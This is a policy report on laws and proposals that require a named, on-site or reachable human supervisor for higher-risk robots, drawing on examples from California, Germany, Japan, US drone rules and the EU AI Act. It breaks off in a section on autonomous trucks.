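# Requirements for a named, on-site or reachable human for higher-risk robots

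## What the requirement is and which robots it applies to

Some laws, permits and safety standards allow a robot to work only while an identified person stands beside it, or is reachable and able to act in time. In August 2026, the Board of Supervisors of San Mateo County, California, directed its staff to draft a permit system for humanoid robots in commercial use, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. The proposal behind the vote, by Supervisor Ray Mueller, would require a trained human on site to supervise every permitted robot at all times (Cartwright, 2026, *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*).

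That person could be there to stop the robot before it hits someone, to tell it what to do when it is stuck, to deal with the aftermath, or so that the county knows whom to hold responsible. These purposes require different skills, and not all of them require someone in the room. In San Francisco, just to the north, residents already hire humanoid robots from Tau Robotics to clean their homes for $30 an hour, and KQED notes that the company's human supervisors work remotely. A remote operator would not meet Mueller's wording, but might be as useful as a person in the home, depending on what is likely to go wrong and how fast.

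### The steward and the four jobs

Lawmakers have not settled on a term for this person. The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle agency, uses "autonomous vehicle test driver" in its regulations for a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company) who is physically present. Other rules use "supervisor", "technical supervisor" or "remote operator". This report uses "steward", which is not a legal term, for any identified natural person who must supervise a deployed robot or answer for it.

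The best available account of what such people do is *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. It distinguishes six roles: operating the equipment, supervising it, making decisions on request, responding to incidents, standing by, and maintaining it. A person can fill each role on site or over a data link. For stewardship, these roles can be grouped into three practical jobs, and the law adds a fourth.

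Watching means monitoring the robot continuously and stepping in without being prompted, because the automation may give no sign of trouble. A driver has this job while a lane-following feature steers, and so does a remote supervisor who has only a live video feed and a stop button.

An adviser responds when the machine sends a request. For example, if a robotaxi's software cannot tell whether a traffic light is red or green, the car sends the question to an operations center and someone there replies. The adviser does not have to watch the car between requests. Under Koopman's test, the job is supervision if the person is supposed to notice the problem, and decision and approval if the automation is.

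Attending means going to the scene after an incident. California's SB 1246 is one example. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes it as a new law with stronger operator support from 2028. The mid-2026 bill text on CalMatters requires makers of driverless vehicles to staff their operations so that "local incident technicians" set out immediately after notice of a crash or other incident. This work is less structured than advising. Koopman describes a responder who has to find out whether someone is trapped under a vehicle that has poor sensing beneath it, and the crash may also have damaged its existing sensors.

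Another job is accountability, which means answering for the deployment in law. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a driverless car can receive a traffic citation (ABC7 San Francisco, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). Because nobody is in the driver's seat, the citation has to go to another party. A person can be accountable without ever operating the controls.

Standing by is better understood as waiting to do one of the other jobs, but it still needs staffing. An on-call person must be alert enough to step in within the time the situation allows. A steward working alone on site may have to be competent at everything, whereas a call center can sort requests and pass them to specialists.

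The robotaxi business is divided over the boundary between watching and advising. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of self-driving technology companies, describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". Koopman reports that the industry uses this kind of language to argue that remote assistants have no significant safety responsibilities and should not be regulated as if they were drivers. He replies that an assistant whose answer changes what the vehicle does has contributed to whatever follows, and that there was no point in asking if no answer could change it. This seems right, since an adviser who wrongly reports a green light has done something dangerous even without controlling the steering. It does not follow that the adviser should carry a driver's full liability, and Koopman does not claim so. He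 ties the responsibility to the particular decision, and thinks it unjust to scapegoat a worker for a mistake that the system made inevitable.

### Terms

The following terms keep one meaning throughout.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| On-site steward | A steward who must be close enough to see the robot and reach its stop control |
| Reachable steward | A steward who may be elsewhere but must answer, act remotely or arrive within a set time |
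| Response window | The longest time that a rule or safety analysis allows between a call for intervention, or the onset of a hazard, and the required human action |
| Intervention time | The time a person actually takes to notice, understand and act |
| Emergency stop | A stop that one deliberate human action starts, in order to avert or reduce a hazard |
| Protective stop | A stop that the machine's own safety system starts without a human |
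| Safe state | The condition in which a stopped robot creates no further hazard |
| Manual override | A means for a person to take control from the autonomous system, to move, release or disable the machine |
| Remote assistance | Advice or new goals that a person sends to a machine, which keeps control of its own motion |
| Remote driving | Real-time control of a machine's motion by a person elsewhere |

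Response window and intervention time are easy to confuse. A regulator or engineer chooses the window, but the intervention time depends on how quickly people can act, and a rule cannot shorten it. If a hazard allows two seconds and a competent person needs four, even a well-trained steward cannot protect against that hazard. An average intervention time within the window offers little reassurance, since the slow interventions are the ones that end in injury.

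The British standards body, BSI (2023), uses "remote" for a person beyond visual line of sight of the vehicle. On that reading, a worker holding a wireless handset on the other side of a dining room is on site. The line between remote assistance and remote driving depends on who controls the motion, whatever job title the company uses. BSI also counts safety-critical intervention from beyond line of sight as remote driving.

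"Manual override" is the loosest of these terms in existing law. A San Francisco Board of Supervisors ordinance on emerging technology in public space calls for testing with an emphasis on safety, "including a manual human override as appropriate". The override could be a steering wheel, a release lever or a button on a phone.

### What makes a deployment higher-risk

A starting point for judging a robot's physical risk is its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots* puts the weight of robots that move among strangers at anything from 40 to 4,000 pounds (18 to 1,800 kg). Force also matters, because a slow arm can still crush a hand. Engineers limit the force of collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, so that a touch is unlikely to injure.

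Walking speed is a poor guide to how dangerous a humanoid is. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering body IEEE, gives the average current humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. Walking at 1.5 metres per second, a robot of that weight has about 74 joules of kinetic energy. A fall that lowers its center of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 520 joules, seven times as much, even with the motors off. According to the report, a humanoid in a catastrophic failure could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

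The people near a robot matter as much as the robot itself. Prather and Keller outline a scale of interaction that runs from full separation, through other robots, trained humans and untrained humans, to vulnerable groups such as children, seniors and patients. They also describe "mediated" surroundings, in which trained people take the lead whenever an untrained person has to deal with the robot. An on-site steward is in effect an attempt to turn a public setting into a mediated one. This could work at a reception desk, but it is harder to see how one steward could mediate for everyone on a crowded pavement.

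Consent also differs between factories and public places. Factory staff have been instructed and know that the robot is there. In public, MassRobotics concluded from a workshop in Boston in September 2025, robots operate among people who have not opted in, have no training and may not want to interact at all. The workshop's view was that the robot must adapt to these people. Participants also wanted emergency crews to be able to identify a robot quickly and intervene, so a usable override cannot depend on the steward alone. They listed unreliable connectivity among the ordinary conditions of public space, and a remote steward cannot be reached when the connection fails.

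Loads and tools add hazards and make a robot harder to stop safely. A payload that is too heavy or held too far from the base can tip the robot over. Cutting the power may also release the load, which is much more dangerous with a pan of boiling broth than with a towel.

Lastly, the requirement depends on whether the robot can stop safely. A robot arm bolted to the floor is conventionally made safe by applying the brakes and cutting the power. A humanoid stopped the same way may fall over, because it stands only by continuously balancing, and Prather and Keller advise designers to assume that a locked pose is unstable. An emergency stop that only cuts power would then cause the accident the steward meant to prevent.

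A stable, motionless machine can also be a hazard if it blocks the way. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic signals went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treated the dead signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, and sent requests for confirmation to human agents. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the requests overwhelmed the agents and the cars froze, blocking intersections and hindering emergency crews. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and staff had to retrieve 64 cars by hand. One emergency dispatcher who called the company spent nearly an hour on hold. Although each car was behaving cautiously, the situation was dangerous because there were so many of them and too few agents to respond when every car needed help at once.

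### Why one rule cannot fit every robot

Lawmakers have tended to sort robots by shape. A 2025 US Senate bill, the Humanoid ROBOT Act, covers machines with a head, torso, arms and legs "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) points out that this wording leaves unclear whether the bill covers two-armed robots on wheels, which share the security weaknesses it addresses. A supervision rule based on shape would have the same problem, because shape is a poor proxy for most of the risk factors. It is a fairly good proxy for whether a robot can be stopped safely, since a robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright without power and a two-legged one does not.

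A robot vacuum does not need a steward. It is light and low, it works mostly in private rooms, and switching it off makes it safe. When a Roomba fails, only its owner is affected, and product safety and liability law already cover the case. But a loosely drafted rule could easily include robot vacuums. The ordinance that San Mateo's supervisors advanced in September 2026 covers "certain robots" that operate partly without human control and use rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). A vacuum in an office has both traits, so whether the ordinance covers it depends largely on what "certain" means.

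A sidewalk delivery robot is also small, but it operates among strangers. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people in Chicago had signed a petition to pause that city's program, and over a quarter of them had filed incident reports, which included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs and strollers. An emergency stop removes the collision hazard but can make the obstruction worse. An attendant walking beside every robot could push it aside, but would make the robot unnecessary, since the attendant could carry the food. The plausible arrangement is a robot that avoids people by itself and a reachable steward who can move it remotely, backed by someone who can go to it within a reasonable time.

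An on-site steward looks most natural for a humanoid in a restaurant. In March 2026, a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began flailing beside a table. The Daily Beast describes three employees trying to restrain it while fumbling with a remote control. An employee had accidentally started a high-energy routine, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reported, and the damage was a few spilled sauces. According to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026), the chain said the robot had not malfunctioned but stood too close to a table. One video is thin evidence, but the restaurant had three people on site and seems to have lacked a stop control that any of them could use immediately. People who restrain a robot by hand also risk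 being hit by it or ending up beneath it.

Technical standards offer the restaurant little help. The main safety standard for industrial robots, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), excludes service robots where the public has access. A separate ISO standard for self-balancing robots was still a committee draft in mid-2026 and covers only industrial settings. Local officials who want some assurance about a humanoid among diners therefore cannot just point to a certificate, which may be partly why asking for a person appeals to them.

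The same request makes much less sense for a driverless truck. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that California's rules of April 2026 lifted a ban on autonomous vehicles above 10,001 pounds (about 4,500 kg) and require up to 500,000 miles of testing and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Even a vehicle at the bottom of that range carries about 1.4 million joules at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), more than 2,000 times the energy of the falling humanoid. An on-site steward would have to ride in the cab and take rest breaks. Industry representatives told ABC7 San Francisco that these trucks can run nearly 24 hours a day because they don't need such breaks. A reachable steward could advise a truck that has already pulled over, or send a technician to it, but the truck has to get itself off the road first.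 Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, and the truck travels another 25 metres for every second that a distant person spends working out what is wrong.

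## Who must be named, and what that person answers for

Laws that require a steward differ on whether the name must be a person's. Germany and Japan require an individual to supervise driverless vehicles, and the United States requires one for small commercial drones. The EU AI Act requires companies to assign oversight to individuals, but doesn't require their names. Some US states require a name on delivery robots, but a company's name is enough.

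| Role | Who identifies or learns of the person | Training | Main powers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle (Germany) | The vehicle's keeper appoints them, and authorities vet them | Engineering qualification, maker's course, driving licence | Deactivate the vehicle, approve maneuvers | Keeper loses the permit; supervisor is liable for negligence |
| Supervisor of level 4 driving (Japan) | The permit holder designates them | Training from the permit holder | End the automated drive, send staff to a crash | Permit holder can lose the permit; some breaches are crimes |
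| Remote pilot in command (US drones) | The aviation regulator certifies them | Knowledge test, refresher every 24 months | Final authority over the flight | Pilot can lose the certificate and pay a fine |
| Person assigned to oversight (EU AI Act) | The company that uses the system assigns them | "Necessary" competence and training | Disregard, override or stop the system | Company pays a fine |

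### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany added driverless vehicles to its road traffic act in 2021. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve maneuvers for it.

The supervisor does not have to watch the road, because the vehicle must be able to drive without permanent monitoring. The supervisor's duties mostly begin with a signal from the vehicle. For example, if a parked truck blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line, the vehicle has to stop, propose a maneuver and send enough data for the supervisor to judge the proposal. The supervisor approves it if the data allow a judgment and the maneuver would not endanger traffic. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function immediately when the system signals the need, respond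 to fault reports, and contact the passengers once the vehicle has put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", in which it stands still in the safest available place with its hazard lights on.

If a supervisor orders a maneuver that would endanger people, the act also requires the vehicle to enter the minimal-risk condition instead of carrying out the order. The vehicle must enter the same condition when the radio link fails. Passengers can deactivate the vehicle too.

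A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets the supervisor's qualifications. The supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, complete a course with the vehicle's maker, and hold a licence for that class of vehicle. The authority checks a police certificate and driving records, and more than three penalty points disqualify a candidate. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must appoint a qualified supervisor or be qualified to do the job itself, and must provide suitable rooms and computer systems.

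With the keeper's consent, the supervisor can use helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These helpers retrain with the maker every year and take a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. After a vehicle puts itself into the minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why before letting it continue, and document the result. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it is removed first and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the recorded data.

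The main sanction is the loss of the permit. The authority must revoke its approval of an operating area if the keeper no longer has qualified staff or can no longer guarantee that someone can deactivate the vehicle. The keeper must report every change of personnel immediately. The ordinance makes running a vehicle without the necessary permits punishable by a fine, but it does not list a supervisor's failure to carry out the investigation as an offence.

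Nobody knows yet how well this works in regular service. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), cites an April 27, 2026 reply from Germany's motor transport authority that no vehicle in the country held a level 4 operating permit. A level 4 vehicle drives itself under set conditions and can reach a safe stop without human help. German experience so far comes from trials, where the ordinance requires the supervisor to be on site.

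In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Germany's digital industry association Bitkom argues that requiring a natural person to hold the role makes large fleets inefficient. It proposes letting a company hold the role, as the operator of a vehicle with "no user in charge" does in the United Kingdom, while employees carry out the tasks in the company's name. Bitkom also objects that a general engineering degree is a poor indication of whether someone can work safely with a particular driving system.

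The objection to requiring a degree seems stronger than the objection to requiring a natural person. A yearly test with simulated breakdowns is much closer to the actual work than a degree in aerospace engineering. It is less clear how much requiring a natural person slows anyone down, because the ordinance allows helpers, so a fleet operator can already build a team around a supervisor.

### Japan, drones and the EU AI Act

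Japan divides the work between a supervisor and on-scene staff. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has allowed level 4 driving with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The permit holder must designate a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or works at a remote monitoring station, and must also have on-scene staff available. A remote supervisor has to check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated drive if it is not. After a crash, the remote supervisor alerts the emergency services and sends the on-scene staff.

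This split makes sense because someone at a screen cannot put out a warning triangle or help a trapped passenger. California's local incident technicians do similar work. The Japanese act requires the permit holder to train its staff but does not require an engineering degree. The commission can suspend or revoke the permit, and failing to take the required steps after a crash is a criminal offence.

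The American remote pilot in command carries the most personal responsibility of the four roles. Part 107 of the US aviation rules, which covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), requires one for every flight. That person is "directly responsible" for the flight and has final authority over it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies people aged 16 or over who pass a knowledge test. Someone else may handle the controls, but only if the pilot can take over immediately. Pilots must show their certificate to police officers and federal inspectors on request. The FAA can revoke the certificate and impose fines of up to $75,000 per violation.

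This much responsibility is easier to justify because the pilot has real control. The pilot can refuse to launch, and commands only one aircraft at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. The model is a poor fit for aircraft that fly themselves. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would make the company, rather than the pilot, responsible for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The company would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, none of whom would need a pilot's certificate. Bitkom wants German road law to move in a similar direction.

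Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act sets no particular qualification and does not require the deployer to report the overseer's name. Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, fall on the provider or deployer, not on the employee.

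Neither article applies yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a revision that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A robot is not automatically high-risk under the Act. One sold as machinery may fall mainly under the EU Machinery Regulation, which provides for its own supervisor.

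### Who needs to know the name

A regulator, a co-worker and a passer-by need different information. The regulator needs to know whether a qualified person holds the role, and whom to question after an accident. German authorities can therefore collect the supervisor's full name and proof of qualifications. They must delete both once they no longer need them, and no later than three years after the vehicle stops operating.

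People who work next to a robot need to know who can stop it during their shift and how to reach that person. Filing the name with a regulator does little to help them. None of the four regimes does much to give workers this information. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but the notice does not have to say who oversees the system. An employer could easily add the name to the shift rota, and a local permit could require that.

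In the US, most drones that need registration must broadcast an identification code, along with the location of the drone and usually of its control station. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can read the code, but only the authorities can match it to a person. Similarly, in Germany, someone who has a legal claim after an accident with an autonomous vehicle can demand its stored data from the keeper, including when a supervisor approved a maneuver, but the data listed in the law do not include the supervisor's name.

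Delivery robots carry more readable labels. Texas requires a marker that clearly states the owner's name, contact information and a unique identification number. Washington state requires much the same of the company that operates the robot. The owner or operator is normally a business, so neither label has to name a human. The number matters because a complaint about "a white robot on Main Street" may fit dozens of machines. MassRobotics lists registration and identification among measures cities could adopt now, without new technology or sweeping regulation.

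A label does not guarantee that anyone will answer. *FIT Guidelines* (Høystad, 2026), a set of design guidelines from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, says that someone should be reachable as long as a robot is active. If a robot is on the street at 11 pm, people should be able to contact a company at 11 pm. The accompanying checklist says the displayed contact should lead to a person with actual control of the robot, not just a customer service line or a chatbot. Actual control is the right test. During the San Francisco blackout, the dispatcher had a number to call but waited on hold for nearly an hour and could not get the cars moved.

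The evidence behind the guidelines is narrower than the advice. Høystad showed 62 people AI-generated pictures of robots that either followed the guidelines or didn't, and the compliant robots scored significantly higher on acceptance. This suggests that visible ownership reassures people, but the survey could not test whether a phone number gets a blocked pavement cleared. The guidelines cover only non-humanoid mobile robots, and they are not entirely consistent about phone support. One passage allows companies to advertise limited phone hours if they are honest about them, but the checklist calls for support whenever the robot is in a public space. The checklist is the better model for a permit condition, because a wheelchair user blocked by a robot needs help even when the office is closed.

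The robot can display a company name, a robot number and a line that reaches whoever is on duty, while the regulator holds the steward's name. This would serve passers-by better than printing the steward's name on the robot, because stewards change with every shift. A worker whose name is on display could also face harassment over a company's decision to operate on a crowded street.

### The case for naming a person

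The usual argument for naming someone is that otherwise nobody may end up responsible. When a robot hurts a pedestrian, the operator can blame the software, the maker can blame how the operator used it, and both can point out that nobody chose the movement that caused the injury. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a learning machine whose behavior they could neither predict nor control.

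However, naming a steward does not by itself close that gap. If the steward could not predict or control the machine either, blaming the steward is no fairer than blaming anyone else. Victims also do not need a named individual to receive compensation, since a company can pay and usually has more money.

A better argument is that someone must have the authority to stop work. Only a person can decide to press a company's stop button, and in a crisis that person should not have to ask permission. "Authority" may therefore be the most important word in Article 26, because an overseer who understands the danger but must wait for a manager is of little use. If the overseer is named in advance, colleagues also know whom to call.

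Still, stewards usually work for the company that loses money when the robot stops. A clear legal duty to stop it can help them. A German supervisor who deactivates a vehicle after a warning can tell a manager who objects that the law required it. A supervisor who acts on a hunch, without any signal from the vehicle, has weaker protection, because the law then allows them to stop the vehicle but does not explicitly require it.

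### The moral crumple zone

The best-known objection comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

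One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised crew stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but the automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and then returned control just as the sensors failed. Without denying that operators make mistakes, Elish argues that control has spread across designers, companies and software, while ideas of responsibility still center on one person at the controls. After the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, prosecutors charged the test driver but not Uber.

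A naming requirement could make this worse. It produces a signature, a training certificate and a log of when the person reacted, all of which are easy to use as evidence against the steward. If the response window is shorter than the time any competent person needs to intervene, the log will show that the steward was late, even though nobody could have responded in time.

One option is to leave liability with the company and give the steward only operational duties. German law on automated driving comes close to this. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the keeper is liable for injury and damage regardless of fault. The only exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a technical defect or an error by the automation. Insurance is compulsory, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The legislature has also doubled the maximum liability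 for injuries caused by automated driving, to €10 million.

The technical supervisor is in a much better legal position than a driver. After an ordinary crash, German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. No such presumption applies to the supervisor, who is liable only for negligently or intentionally breaching one of the listed duties. These duties are also fairly realistic, because the supervisor has to approve a maneuver only if the vehicle's data allow a judgment, and the vehicle must call for help with enough time to spare. For compensation, these rules mostly answer Elish's concern.

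Insurance cannot keep a supervisor out of prison or restore a career. German criminal law applies to individuals, not companies, so a prosecutor who suspects negligent homicide has to look for a human defendant. An engineer or manager may have contributed more to the death, but the supervisor's part is usually the easiest to trace. American drone pilots are even more exposed, because the regulator can fine them personally and take away the certificate they need for work.

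Good records could protect a steward as well as incriminate one. German keepers must store transmission delays, available bandwidth, system status and the commands sent to the vehicle, and these might show that a picture arrived late or that a warning never came. But the keeper, often the supervisor's employer, holds the data. The act lets third parties demand data to defend themselves against legal claims, but does not make clear whether the keeper's own employee counts as a third party. A naming rule should settle this by giving the steward access to the full record of an incident.

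Bitkom's proposal could be part of a fairer arrangement. Under it, the fleet operator would bear the main responsibility for operations, because it controls where the vehicles run, who monitors them and how they are maintained. That is a good reason to name the company on the permit. The permit could still require the company to record which employee has the power to stop each robot on each shift. This would not make large fleets harder to run, because companies need such a rota anyway. The employee would answer for ignoring a call they could have handled, and the company would answer for hazards that left nobody enough time to act.

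## Rules that require a person on site

Requiring a steward on site costs operators much more than requiring only a named one, because a remote employee can look after robots in several cities, while an on-site steward can only look after those in the same place. Lawmakers have nevertheless imposed or tried to impose on-site requirements for humanoids, delivery robots, tractors and trucks.

| Rule or proposal | Where the person must be | What became of it |
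|---|---|---|
| San Mateo County, robots in businesses (2026) | On site at all times | Softened in the August resolution; absent from TechSpot's account of the September ordinance |
| San Francisco, sidewalk delivery robots (2017) | Within 30 feet (9 m) | Still in the city's code, for test permits only |
| California, self-propelled farm machines (1970s) | At the machine's controls | Still in force, but relaxed for fields without workers |
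| AB 2286, heavy trucks (2024) | In the vehicle | Vetoed |
| AB 33, commercial deliveries (2025) | With the vehicle | Endorsed by San Francisco in July 2025; state rules of 2026 opened the way to driverless heavy trucks |

### San Mateo County's resolution and ordinance

San Mateo County's on-site steward requirement began as one item in a proposal mostly about fire and jobs. Mueller told Cartwright he had seen the effects of "thermal runaway" battery fires, which keep heating themselves and need special firefighting equipment. He also said humanoids can be unpredictable, get in the way of evacuations and take service jobs. Under his proposal, businesses would have to show that their robots had kill switches, met sanitation and disability access standards, and had no active recalls or pattern of catastrophic failure.

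An on-site steward would help with only some of this. In an evacuation, the steward could lead diners around a robot that had stopped in a doorway, or perhaps drag it out of the way. If the battery caught fire, the steward could clear the room and call the fire department, but would not have the equipment to put out the fire.

The resolution that the supervisors adopted unanimously on August 11, 2026 is worded more softly than Mueller's proposal. It asks staff to consider continuous supervision by a trained person on site "to the extent feasible", along with accessible kill switches. Whether the supervision requirement has any effect could depend on how "feasible" is defined. A restaurant could argue that a full-time attendant is not feasible because the robot would then cost more than a waiter. If the county wants to excuse only the places where an attendant physically cannot stand, it has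 to specify that in the ordinance.

The stated aims of the legislation were also a little inconsistent. KQED reports that Mueller did not intend it to prohibit the technology or put guardrails on it, although a trained attendant beside every robot would be a substantial guardrail. Julie Lind of the San Mateo County Central Labor Council, who supported the measure, wanted guardrails because the technology is so new, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026).

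On September 15 the supervisors voted 4-0 to advance an ordinance. It covers battery-powered, partly autonomous robots that use cameras or sensors in spaces open to workers or the public, according to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026). A robot no longer has to look human to need a permit. But the ordinance applies only in unincorporated areas, as The Almanac notes, so a restaurant in the city of San Mateo would not need a permit.

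The September terms are mainly about employment. A business must assess the robot's economic impact and, for each worker it displaces, either offer another job at equal or better pay, give 60 days' notice with severance, or pay a fee into a county retraining fund. It must also disclose information about the robot's safety and manufacturer. TechSpot does not list an on-site steward among the terms. The county could still add one as a permit condition, but the requirement that distinguished Mueller's first proposal seems to have become less prominent within six weeks. As of September 18, final adoption was still pending, and the ordinance would take effect 30 days after adoption.

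### Thirty feet on San Francisco's sidewalks

San Francisco's rule for delivery robots is much more precise, though it began as a proposed ban. Supervisor Norman Yee introduced it in 2017, after a company launched delivery robots in the city. The pedestrian group Walk SF and Senior Disability Action backed him. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that the city should not ban potentially innovative technologies, as SFBay's *Delivery robot regulations advance to board vote* reports. Yee settled for requiring permits instead of a ban.

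The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) still includes the deleted text, so readers can see how bargaining changed the rules. An earlier draft would have banned the robots and made every trip a misdemeanor, with up to six months in jail. A later draft asked companies for a plan to keep each robot within 15 feet of its operator and capped its speed at 2 miles per hour. The supervisors removed the 15-foot plan, raised the speed limit to 3 miles per hour, and required a human operator to stay within 30 feet throughout testing.

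The ordinance gives no reason for choosing 30 feet. At that distance, the operator can see what the robot is doing but cannot grab it. If the robot is moving directly away at its top speed of 1.3 metres per second, an operator running at 4 metres per second needs about 3.4 seconds to catch it, during which the robot travels another 4.4 metres. An operator walking briskly needs nearly a minute. The distance therefore makes sense only if the operator carries a wireless control. The San Francisco Public Works Code, which now contains the rule, requires applicants to submit instructions for bringing the robot to a complete stop, but its operating requirements do not include such a control.

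KTVU's *SF's Proposed ban on delivery robots dropped in favor of permit program* described the companion as someone "who can take control quickly". That would have been a better legal test than a distance in feet, or at least a useful addition to it.

The code also forbids criminal penalties against employees, including the steward, when a business breaks the rules. The company faces civil penalties of up to $500 a day or administrative penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. Other cities could copy this simple protection for employees against the scapegoating that Elish describes.

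The permits cover testing only, and commercial operation remains illegal. Each company may test up to three robots, with a limit of nine across the city, and the robots must stay in light industrial districts. A permit lasts 180 days and can be extended up to twice, by 90 days each time.

Postmates, a delivery company, obtained a permit for its Serve robot. Automotive Fleet reported that a human pilot would monitor the robot remotely during the tests. The code had no exemption for remote monitoring, so the pilot would have been in addition to the person on the sidewalk. By January 2026, Serve's robots were delivering food in Los Angeles, Miami and Atlanta, but San Francisco was still a future market, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Your future delivery order in SF might be dropped off* (2026). The 30-foot rule alone does not explain Serve's absence from the city, because a company also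 cannot build a business on three robots that may not make commercial deliveries.

In 2026, San Jose's transport officials instead proposed year-long operating permits, with possible rules on how fast and where robots may travel. Two companies already had 35 robots in the city, almost four times San Francisco's limit, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. Rules on speed and location constrain the robot itself, so they work even when nobody is watching it.

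### An operator at the tractor's controls

The longest dispute is about tractors. Since the 1970s, a California workplace rule has required every self-propelled farm machine to have an operator at its controls. Agri-Pulse, a farm policy news service, reports that the rule aimed to prevent rollovers and jumps from moving machines, which had killed or injured field workers. Under a narrow exception, the operator of a machine that follows a furrow at up to 2 miles per hour may walk alongside it, within 10 feet of the controls.

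In 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, which writes California's workplace safety standards, to change the rule. The association argued that the rule would negate many of the benefits of automated equipment, according to ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation* (2018). Its proposed amendment would have allowed "an operator not on the equipment" if the farmer followed the manufacturer's instructions, according to the board. In practice, each manufacturer would have decided how far away the operator could be. The board rejected the petition in 2019.

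Monarch Tractor, which makes tractors that can run with or without a driver, tried again, arguing that the rule was ambiguous about autonomous machines. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the standards, disagreed. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* (2022) records the agency's view that the rule clearly requires an operator at the controls, even though its text never mentions self-driving tractors. The board rejected the petition 4 to 3 in June 2022, according to the Far West Equipment Dealers Association (FWEDA), which had supported the petition.

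One supporter of the petition argued that removing the operator from the tractor removes the hazard altogether, Agri-Pulse reported after the vote. This is true of the hazard the rule was written for, because a tractor that rolls over cannot crush a driver who is not there. But a driver also watches for people on foot, and a driverless tractor can still run over a worker bending down between the vines.

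In August 2024 Cal/OSHA dropped its general opposition to autonomous farm vehicles, which it had previously required to have a person on board. Under its memo, farmers could use driverless machines only when no workers were in the "zone of danger".

Keeping workers away from the machine works well for some jobs. GUSS, a company that makes driverless orchard sprayers, already keeps workers out of the orchard because of the chemicals. One person sits in a pickup truck beside the field and monitors up to eight machines on a laptop, its chief operating officer told Rice Farming. The approach works badly for jobs such as hand harvesting, where a crew has to walk next to the machine. Bryan Little, who represents farm employers, objected to the memo in the same article because many types of farm work require people to be around.

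### Trucks and commercial deliveries

California's AB 2286 would have required a human safety operator in the cab of every autonomous vehicle above 10,001 pounds on the state's roads. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He had vetoed a similar bill the year before, saying the state's motor vehicle agency already had enough authority to regulate autonomous trucks.

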